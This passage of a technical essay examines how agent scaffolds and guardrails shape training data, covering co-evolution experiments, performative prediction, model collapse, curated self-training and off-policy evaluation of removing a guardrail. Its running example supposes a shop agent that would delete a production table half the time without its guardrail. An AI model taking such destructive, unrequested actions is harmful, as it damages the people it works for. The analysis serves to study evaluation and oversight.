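Some developers accept the coupling and improve the model and its scaffold together. In each of three rounds of *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), another language model reads the agent's failures, attributes them to planning, tool use or memory, and rewrites that part of the scaffold. Two stages of tests narrow eight candidate scaffolds to the best two. The trainer then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each one, using that scaffold's successful trajectories.

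Training the model and rewriting the scaffold both helped. On ToolHop, a benchmark in which the agent has to chain several tools, a 4-billion-parameter model initially gave the right answer 41.0% of the time. Training only the model raised this to 46.7%, rewriting only the scaffold to 50.3%, and doing both to 52.8%.

To test how well the parts fit each other, Chen and colleagues combined scaffolds and models from different rounds on API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark.

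| Combination | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First scaffold with its own model | 69.30% |
| Final scaffold with earlier models | 71.93% on average |
| Final model with earlier scaffolds | 71.06% on average |
| Final scaffold with its own model | 77.19% |

They attribute the gap of five to six points between the final pair and the mixed pairs to compatibility. However, each mixed pair also contains an older model or scaffold, which may simply be worse. Relative to the first pair, the final scaffold added 2.63 points on average with earlier models, and the final model added 1.76 points with earlier scaffolds. If these improvements were independent, the final pair should score roughly 73.7%. It scored 3.5 points more, which suggests some of the gain came from the match between model and scaffold.

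The percentages fit a test set of 114 tasks, so those 3.5 points probably amount to about four tasks. The result points in the same direction as the comparison by Peng and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence. The mismatch was also milder, since all the scaffolds were derived from the same one.

A scaffold fitted to a model can become outdated as the model learns. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model in three ways, giving it the same kind of written guidance each time. The model solved an average of 38.3% of tasks across three benchmarks with a basic scaffold, and 41.7% with tools and automatic feedback that another model had designed around the untrained model. It solved 44.9% when the other model kept revising the tools during training.

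The tool described earlier that began to run tests automatically came from one of those later revisions. The change responded to a habit the model picked up during training, so designers could not have planned for it beforehand. Revising the scaffold in response to such habits is a sensible way to build a product, but each revision can also take over work that the model has stopped doing.

### When imitating an expert backfires

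A fitted scaffold also affects which trajectories make good training data. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven office and software tasks, including payroll audits, budget approvals and website management. The student model was the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and the expert was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated search first rewrote the scaffold to address the student's failures, which raised the student's average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%.

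The expert did even better in the new scaffold, scoring 93.6%, so its successful trajectories looked like good training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the student on them and on some of the student's own successes.

| Training of the student | In the basic scaffold | In the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Imitation of the expert | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Expert corrections to the student's own attempts | Not tested | 79.7% |

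Imitation helped in the basic scaffold but lowered the success rate on all seven tasks in the evolved scaffold, by 4 to 30 points. The same thing happened with a second student, Google's Gemma 4, on the one task it was tested on. The evolved scaffold raised its score from 46.7% to 55.6%, and imitation then lowered it to 41.1%.

Yu and colleagues explain that the student had learned to plan like the expert without the skill to carry out those plans, so it no longer suited a scaffold built around its own earlier habits. In one payroll audit, the scaffold told the agent to check its output once before finishing. Before imitating the expert, the student did this and finished in 14 to 20 steps. Afterward, it computed the correct result but displayed the same output 29 times and ran for 78 steps without submitting it. Planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of the student's failures.

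The rise in planning errors accounts for only part of the loss. If we apply these shares to the average failure rates, planning errors rose from about 0.2 to 5.4 in every 100 runs, while failures overall rose by 14.9. Errors from missing knowledge also rose, from about 10 to 16 in every 100 runs, because the student failed more often. They fell slightly as a share of failures, which Yu and colleagues count as a benefit of imitation. The student also had more successes to lose in the evolved scaffold. Planning errors increased almost as much in the basic one, where it was already failing most of the time.

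Their alternative keeps the training data close to what the student does by itself. An automated agent reviews the student's failed attempts in the evolved scaffold and finds the turn where each went wrong. The expert rewrites only that turn, and the student trains on the result. The rest of each trajectory is the student's own, so the student's pace and use of the scaffold hardly change.

This method avoided the damage, and planning errors stayed at 1.8% of failures. It is less clear that it improved the student, because the gain of 1.7 points is about one and a half times its standard error. The training set had about 500 examples, so the method may be safe partly because it changes the model very little.

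A successor has the same problem if it learns from a stronger model's logs. Suppose a company runs a large model in its product and trains a small, cheap one on the trajectories. Even with the same scaffold and tools, the small model may learn a way of working that it can't sustain. Comparing the small model before and after training in that scaffold would reveal this, but comparing them only in a basic test scaffold could show an improvement, as it did here.

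### When training in several scaffolds helps

Training data helps most clearly when it includes the scaffold in which the model will run. Peng and colleagues trained their main model on about 95,000 trajectories from mini-swe-agent and 12,000 from OpenHands, including productive parts of failed attempts. After this training, and before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 64.3% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands.

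The model trained on the 12,000 OpenHands trajectories alone had scored 53.5% in OpenHands. Adding many mini-swe-agent trajectories came with a gain of 8.6 points, although training on mini-swe-agent alone had been useless in OpenHands. The model probably learned how to repair software from all the data, but needed some examples in OpenHands' format to use that skill there. Only 11% of the trajectories were in that format. The larger collection also covered more tasks and used a second teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how small the share could be.

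Le and colleagues summarize similar results from OpenForgeRL, a system for training agents inside existing scaffolds. A personal-assistant model trained only in ZeroClaw improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, two scaffolds it had not seen. When the developers added both to the training, the gains grew to 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training in one scaffold can therefore carry over to others, contrary to the view of Peng and colleagues that a model needs several to generalize well, but the gains were much larger when the model also trained in the scaffolds used for the test.

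The gain also depends on how familiar the model already is with the scaffold. Le and colleagues report that another system, Polar, trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in four coding scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code. The Qwen developers made both the model and Qwen Code, so the model may have been familiar with that scaffold before this training.

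It is much less certain that variety prepares a model for scaffolds it has never seen. Peng and colleagues' main model solved 45.0% of tasks in Kimi-CLI, against 3.6% for OpenSWE-32B. This is encouraging, but the two models also differed in their teachers, tasks and amount of data. Le and colleagues controlled their data carefully but didn't include a model trained in a single scaffold, so their study can't show whether variety helped.

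The KwaiKAT Team trained its model in many scaffolds and also randomized tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates. The idea is that a model can't rely on details that keep changing. However, the team ran its benchmark comparisons in Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, and didn't report results for a version trained without this variety. The results show that a model trained this way can be strong, but not how well it works in an unfamiliar scaffold.

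A convincing test would train two models on equal amounts of data for the same tasks, one in a single scaffold and one in several, then run both in a scaffold that neither was trained in. It would also need stronger models, since nearly all of these experiments trained models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked well in a scaffold that the search had fitted to a much weaker model. Its average rose from 84.4% to 93.6%, though two thirds of that gain came from a single task. The strongest models may therefore adapt to new formats more easily than most of these experiments suggest.

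A company training on its own deployment log starts with data from one scaffold. It can convert some of the recorded tool calls into another format without running the agent again, because reading a file is the same action in either syntax. But conversion doesn't add decisions that the original scaffold made for the agent. If that scaffold ran the tests automatically, for example, the log contains no step in which the agent chose to run them. The company needs new attempts in the other scaffold to get those steps, and the results in OpenHands suggest that even a modest number may be worth collecting.

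## Repeated retraining: how the scaffold's influence builds up over generations

Once a company deploys a successor, the successor's sessions fill the next log. At Cursor's pace of about five hours per cycle, a model could have hundreds of ancestors within a few months. If the scaffold stays the same, it shapes every log. Its influence can fade, hold steady or grow, depending on how each model affects the data for the next.

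### When a model changes the data it learns from

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that result from deploying a model with weights $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it causes:

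$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Companies usually can't minimize this directly, because they see $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ only after deploying $\theta$. They retrain on the latest data instead, which Perdomo and colleagues call *repeated risk minimization*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

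A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is the best model for the data it causes. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would cause.

The two can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + (0.2 + 0.2\theta)x$, where $x$ is a visible sign, +1 or −1, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the predictions are exactly right and the average squared error is 0.1875. At $\theta = 0.33$ the predictions are too extreme, but the error is lower, at 0.183, because extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish this *steering* of the data from ordinary learning.

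Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the weights change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks when the condition holds.

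If the data change too abruptly in response to the model, retraining may never settle. One of their counterexamples adapts easily to agents. Suppose a company gives extra help only on tasks that the model predicts will fail, and that these tasks always succeed when they get the help and fail otherwise. A model that predicts failure then produces a log full of successes, so its successor predicts success. The company withdraws the help, every task fails, and the next model predicts failure again.

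Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, stable and optimal points lie within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other. Even so, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a problem in which, for $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) studies a case where the model affects both the average and the spread of the data. The risk at the stable point exceeds the minimum by a fraction $\sigma^2/(1-\mu)^2$ of that minimum, where $\mu$ is the effect on the average and $\sigma$ the effect on the spread. If both are 0.5, the stable model has twice the lowest possible risk.

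Nothing in the stable model's own data reveals this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for that reason.

### Adding the scaffold to the map

These papers don't treat the scaffold as a separate input. The following extension applies their definitions to agents and isn't a result from the literature.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta, H)$ be the data that weights $\theta$ produce inside scaffold $H$. A model $\theta_H$ is stable inside $H$ if

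$$\theta_H = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_H, H)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

When the operator switches to a scaffold $H'$, the data come from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_H, H')$, which the equation does not cover. The model may perform badly on this distribution, and the next round of retraining may move the weights away from $\theta_H$.

Both happen in the shop if the developer trains on proposed actions and keeps only sessions in which the table survived. While a guardrail blocks every deletion, the table always survives, so the developer drops no sessions. A model that imitates this log perfectly still proposes deletion 50% of the time, and so does every later generation. Without the guardrail, the same model destroys the table in 100 of 200 tempting sessions. The developer drops those sessions, and the next model never proposes a deletion.

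With other logs, the guardrail's rule can build up in the weights. The table shows four generations of ideal imitators behind a guardrail that catches 90% of deletions and stays on throughout.

| Log | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Pruned | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Proposed actions, surviving tables only | 50% | 47% | 45% | 42% |

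In the last row, the model learns only from the deletions that the guardrail misses, and proposals take 28 rounds to fall to 5%. With a guardrail that catches 99% of deletions, they would take 293 rounds, so the model learns more slowly from this kind of log when the guardrail is better.

### How a small lift grows fivefold

Perdomo and colleagues' condition applies to models that influence their data weakly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines strong influence. In one example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction itself.

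Let $f_t(x)$ be the prediction for item $x$ in round $t$. The average outcome is $s(x) + b f_t(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the model, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared error sets the next prediction equal to this average:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = s(x) + b f_t(x).$$

If $b$ is between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to $s(x)/(1-b)$, and the remaining distance is multiplied by $|b|$ each round. If $b$ is 1 or more, the developer can add a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ to the loss, which divides the right-hand side by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges as long as $|b| < 1+\delta$. When the feedback is equally strong for every item, the final predictions are proportional to the stable signal, so the model ranks the videos by quality even if quality accounts for only a small part of watch time.

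Hardt's paper doesn't discuss scaffolds, but we can add a constant lift $c$ for a scaffold's help. The predictions then settle at $(s+c)/(1-b)$, so the feedback multiplies the lift by $1/(1-b)$ as well.

Suppose a model predicts how often the shop's agent will complete a type of task. When users see a high prediction, they describe the task more carefully and give the agent more time, which makes success more likely. If the success rate equals a stable signal of 0.1 plus feedback of 0.8 times the prediction, then with repeated retraining both the prediction and the success rate settle at $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. The company then turns on retries, which add 0.05 to the success rate. After more retraining, both settle at $0.15/0.2 = 0.75$, so the initial gain of 5 percentage points has grown to 25.

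Once the system has settled at 75%, the company turns retries off again.

| Round after the change | Success rate after adding retries | Success rate after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 66% |
| 3 | 62% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| Eventually | 75% | 50% |

In the first round without retries, the model still predicts 75%, and users still behave accordingly, so the success rate is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.70$. An operator who tests the change for one round would conclude that retries add 5 points to the success rate. The other 20 points disappear only as the company keeps retraining.

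The penalty can limit this growth. With $\delta = 0.2$, the predictions settle at 25% without retries and 37.5% with them, so retries raise the predictions by half as much. However, the penalty also makes the predictions too low. With retries, the model predicts 37.5%, but the agent succeeds 45% of the time.

Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from three consecutive models. After the company adds retries, the predictions go from 50% to 55% to 59%. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so $b = 0.8$, and the part that doesn't depend on the model is $0.55 - 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.15$. But this calculation can't separate the 0.15 into 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for the retries. The effect of a scaffold that never changes can't be distinguished from the rest of the stable signal, and retraining preserves it in the same way.

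Changing the scaffold would separate the two, but it would distort the estimate of the feedback if nobody accounted for the change. For example, if the company removed retries after the second prediction, the third prediction would be 54%, and the same formula would give a feedback of −0.2.

A more direct test for feedback is to vary the predictions on purpose. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) temporarily replace the model's predictions by assigning one label to some regions of the data and another label to the rest. They swap the labels at regular intervals and check whether the number of cases in each region follows the swaps. The method worked well in simulations, though it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without any feedback. Using it in the shop would mean deliberately showing some users wrong predictions.

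### Models trained on their own output

Language models can also learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that models can degrade when each generation trains only on the output of the previous one. Rare events disappear first. Later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. They named this *model collapse*.

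Rare behaviors can disappear over repeated retraining mainly because each dataset is finite. Suppose a useful behavior, such as checking for a backup before a risky migration, appears in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and each generation learns from 1,000 sessions. The chance that those sessions contain no example is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If they contain none, a model that imitates them perfectly never shows the behavior, so later logs can't contain it either. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in the training procedure add other errors.

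Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text generated by the previous round's model. The models still learned part of the task but made more errors than the model trained on the original text. When each round kept 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers seldom throw old data away. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose when they replaced the previous data with each generation's stories, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the originals. Adding more synthetic stories without keeping the originals only slowed the rise in error.

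They also worked out the effect exactly for linear regression. If the first model has an error of $E$, the $n$th model has an error of $nE$ when new data replace old, but only

$$E \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64\,E$$

when the data accumulate. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

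GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in this experiment. Accumulation kept later models close to that first dataset, even though models had written it. If a company's first dataset is a log shaped by a scaffold, keeping that log in the training data would also preserve the scaffold's influence.

Hardt's analysis of language models shows how slowly new data can correct such a start. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of some reliable source, such as sessions in which people did the work themselves, and let $P_t$ be the model's distribution in round $t$. If a share $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the current model and the rest from the reliable source, then

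$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

With 10% reliable data, the distance to $P^*$ halves in about seven rounds. If the company instead keeps everything in a growing pool and adds the same mixture each round, the distance after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the company has already completed. Discarding old, heavily scaffolded logs therefore speeds up the correction but gives up protection against collapse.

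The equation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and newer work gives less reason for optimism about small amounts of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small, fixed shares may not be enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that image-generating diffusion models drift further and further from the true distribution even when a fixed share of each training set is fresh data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of data changes over time.

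### When each round selects the best output

Deployment logs differ from these experiments because users, tests and filters choose what to keep. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which people pick their favorite from several outputs and the next model trains on the winners. If $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$ and they choose from a very large number of outputs, the new distribution is

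$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

The scaffold's preference compounds with each round of retraining. If one round doubles the odds of one output over another, ten rounds multiply them by 1,024. Ferbach and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training directly on the reward with a penalty for moving away from the first model, and that the penalty weakens with every round. Average reward rises to its maximum, and differences in reward between outputs disappear.

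They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When a classifier favored airplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. In a second test, the classifier kept the images it was most confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of each training set was real images, the mix stayed roughly even while the average reward still rose.

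The shop's filter, which wrongly rejected two thirds of immediate test-table deletions, would have a similar effect. One round of retraining raised the share of sessions in which the agent asked first from 25% to 50%. If the filter stayed in place, the share would rise to 75% in the next generation, then 90%, then 96%. The agent would almost never delete a test table without asking, although no one wanted that. If half of every training set came from the original, unfiltered sessions, the share would settle at 50%.

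Keeping original data may not help against people who select outputs maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from them.

With an accurate filter, repeated selection can greatly improve a model. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), directing Mars rovers (Rovers) and solving Sokoban puzzles. A program checked every plan, and each new generation trained on the shortest valid plan found so far for each solved task. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many tasks in Blocksworld and Sokoban and five times as many in Rovers. It also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the first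 model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

The checker didn't help the model solve the tasks, so the improvement is in the weights and should survive the checker's removal. But the model was tested on the same tasks it was trained on, and the checker accepted only correct plans, whereas users and automated tests make mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on selected outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward that nobody has written down. They warn that a biased checker's errors could accumulate over generations, and that the hidden reward could work against safety training.

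Other experiments have also found problems with longer loops. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models that improved at a task, then got worse as they kept training on it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews several methods whose gains stalled or reversed after many rounds. It also cites a case in which first-attempt success rose, but answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems fell. For an agent that can retry, the loss of variety can cancel part of the gain.

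Researchers disagree about how serious this is. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, some see collapse as the natural result of self-training, while others see an engineering problem that better data selection and rewards can solve. The survey notes that some failures are hard to detect from inside a loop, because the loop is evaluated by its own criteria. Running the model without its usual scaffold is one way to get outside evidence.

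### Where the theory fits agents poorly

The convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum. Large neural networks don't have one, so nobody can calculate $\gamma/\beta$ for a language model to check whether its retraining loop is safe. Guardrails also make the data less predictable, because a small change in how the model writes a command can determine whether a rule catches it, and a missed command can have very different consequences from a blocked one.

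The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption can fail for agents because users remember what an agent did to their files, and developers revise the scaffold as the model changes, as Tang and colleagues did with their testing tool. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to environments with memory and to reinforcement learning, but these require additional assumptions about how strongly the environment reacts.

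Real logs are also finite, and Kabra and Patel prove for a simple case that retraining on the same number of samples each round never fully settles. With feedback of 0.8, the predictions keep fluctuating with a variance 2.8 times that of a single round's sampling error. Collecting more data in each round than in the last fixes this, as does an increasingly strong penalty for moving away from the previous model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops ways to measure the uncertainty that earlier errors pass on to later models.

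A guardrail that always blocks an action breaks another assumption, *common support*. Hardt allows a deployed model to change how often each situation occurs, but every situation must remain possible. In the shop, no session ever continues after a table is lost. This limits what anyone can estimate from the logs and means the loop no longer has a unique stable point. Suppose two models behave identically in every logged session, but after losing a table, one would restore the backup and the other would overwrite it. Both are stable, and further rounds behind the same guardrail would never favor the first over the second.

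## What the logs can and cannot say about the agent without its scaffold

Before removing a scaffold, an operator wants to know how well the successor will do without it. Testing it on real customers could be dangerous, so the operator may try to estimate its performance from the logs instead. Estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy evaluation*. In the earlier notation, the log comes from weights $\theta$ inside scaffold $H$, and the operator wants to estimate $J(\theta', H')$, the average reward of the successor in a bare scaffold $H'$.

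### Reweighting the log

Suppose the shop's agent can repair a faulty program by either patching one line or rewriting the file. The system prompt includes an instruction to make small changes, so the logged agent patches in 80% of sessions and rewrites in 20%. Without that prompt, the successor would patch in 40% and rewrite in 60%. In 1,000 logged sessions, 720 of 800 patches and 120 of 200 rewrites succeeded, for an overall success rate of 84%.

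The *inverse propensity score* (IPS) estimator gives each session a weight that depends on how much more often the successor would have taken the recorded action:

$$\hat J_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the action and $r_i$ the reward. The target policy $\pi$ is the successor without the scaffold. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is the old model and its scaffold together, since both influenced which action ran. Each patch gets a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and each rewrite gets $0.6/0.2 = 3$, so the estimate is $(720 \times 0.5 + 120 \times 3)/1{,}000 = 72\%$.

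To see why this works, let $\bar r(x,a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ in situation $x$. The log contains each action with probability $\pi_0$, which cancels:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\bar r(x,a).$$

The 200 rewrites account for most of the total weight, so the estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted sessions. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with off-policy data, measures this loss with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights. In this example it is 500, so the log is about as informative as 500 sessions with the successor itself.

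### Adding a prediction of the reward

Another approach, the *direct method*, trains a model to predict the reward of each action and averages its predictions over the actions the successor would take. The predictions vary less than the weights do, but they can be wrong in ways that more data won't correct. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. For a policy that chooses at random, their estimator becomes

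$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8 for patches and rewrites alike. The direct method then gives 80%. The logged patches did better than predicted by 0.1 on average and the rewrites did worse by 0.2, so the weighted correction is $-0.08$ and the final estimate is again 72%.

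The estimator is called *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the predicted rewards or the probabilities are right. It also helps when both are slightly off, because its bias depends on the product of the two errors. If every prediction is 0.1 too high and every weight is 10% too small, the direct method is off by 0.1 and IPS by about 0.07, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.01. In tests on nine classification datasets, Dudík and colleagues found that it had much less bias than the direct method and less random error than IPS.

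### Fifty steps instead of one

An agent's session contains many actions, and the session's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the successor is 1.1 times as likely as the logging policy to take each of 50 recorded actions, the session's weight is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. If it is 0.9 times as likely to take each action, the weight is about 0.005, so the first session counts roughly 23,000 times as much as the second.

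Such extremes are rare when the policies are similar. If each recorded action is equally likely to have a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9, the average squared weight over 50 actions is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.6$, and 1,000 sessions have an effective sample size of about 600. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the average squared weight is $1.25^{50} \approx 70{,}000$, and a million sessions have an effective sample size of about 14.

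Measurements on language models look more like the second case. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used 500 recorded hospital stays to evaluate a language model's treatment decisions. The effective sample size was 2.1, even though the analysis capped the ratio at each step.

The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a session, but a coding agent usually gets its reward at the end, when the tests run, so nearly all the ratios still apply.

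### What an absolute guardrail removes

IPS requires the logging policy to have *support* for the target policy, meaning that $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$ whenever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. A guardrail that always blocks an action breaks this condition because the action never takes effect in a logged session.

Suppose that in the shop's tempting state, the bare successor deletes the table half the time and asks the user otherwise. In the log, the agent always ends up asking, so each question gets a weight of $0.5/1 = 0.5$. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and $-100$ for a lost table, the IPS estimate for this state is 0.5, because the estimator in effect gives every deletion a reward of zero. The true value is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$.

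Using the proposed actions instead makes the estimate worse. Suppose the old model also proposed deletion half the time. Then every ratio is 1, and the estimate is also 1 because the log pairs each proposed deletion with the outcome of the question that replaced it.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines the *support divergence* as the probability that the target policy takes an action the logging policy never takes, and proves that this probability and the expected weight add up to 1. An average weight below 1 can therefore warn that actions are missing from the log. In the tempting state the average weight is 0.5, so half of the successor's behavior there is missing. The log can show how much is missing, but not what would happen in those cases.

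### Bounds on the missing part

An analyst can still calculate the best and worst possible results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part the log covers and a part it doesn't. The analyst estimates the covered part by reweighting, then assumes first the lowest and then the highest possible rewards for the rest.

Suppose the log covers 95% of what the successor would do, and the average reward on that part is 0.8. The covered part then contributes $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the other 5% contributes between 0 and 0.05, so the true value is between 0.76 and 0.81, which is precise enough for most decisions.

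If a failure can cost 100, the lower bound becomes

$$0.76 + 0.05 \times (-100) = -4.24,$$

while the upper bound stays at 0.81. The same log now says almost nothing about whether removing the guardrail is safe. Collecting more sessions behind the guardrail wouldn't narrow the interval, because they would leave the same 5% uncovered.

Khan and colleagues narrow such intervals by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Suppose every uncovered case is similar enough to a covered one that its average reward must be at least 0.6. The lower bound in the example with rewards between 0 and 1 then rises from 0.76 to 0.79. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses the same kind of assumption where data are scarce but not absent, and gives an interval there instead of relying on a few cases.

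The assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes is hard to defend for a guardrail, because the developer placed it where outcomes change abruptly. The commands that delete "orders" and "orders_test" look almost the same, but only deleting "orders" ruins the shop. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to decide which cases count as similar. For the shop, that would mean comparing how the business uses the two tables, and the log may not contain that information.

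*DOLCE* (2025) describes another response, evaluating a different policy that stays within the log's support. The shop's developer could estimate how well the successor would do with deletion still blocked, but that estimate wouldn't tell the operator whether to remove the guardrail.

### Learning from a log with gaps

The missing support also affects training. A standard off-policy learner searches for the policy with the highest IPS estimate, and Sachdeva and colleagues show that this can fail badly even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1. IPS counts those rewards as 0, the highest possible, so the bad policy's estimated value is also −0.1 and the learner may choose it.

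They compared three kinds of remedy:

- *Restricting the actions* forbids everything the logging policy never did. The system has to work out what the logging policy would have allowed each time it acts, which for the shop amounts to keeping the guardrail. After several rounds of retraining, it has to check the whole series of earlier policies.
- *Extrapolating the rewards* fills in a value for each unsupported action. The value can be the lowest possible reward or a model's prediction. The doubly robust estimator does the latter automatically, since no logged reward can correct its predictions for those actions.
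- *Restricting the policies* allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability to a chosen share $\kappa$. The learner can enforce the limit by keeping the average weight close enough to 1, without a reward model or access to the old policy.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on an image classification dataset and on credit card data, setting every logged action probability below 1% to zero. Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, especially when they shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. For unsupported actions, using predicted rewards generally worked better than assuming the lowest possible reward. Restricting the policies and the doubly robust method both did well on both datasets, but the doubly robust method got worse when the reward model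 was given fewer of the input features, while policy restriction did not. They therefore recommend policy restriction for most practical uses.

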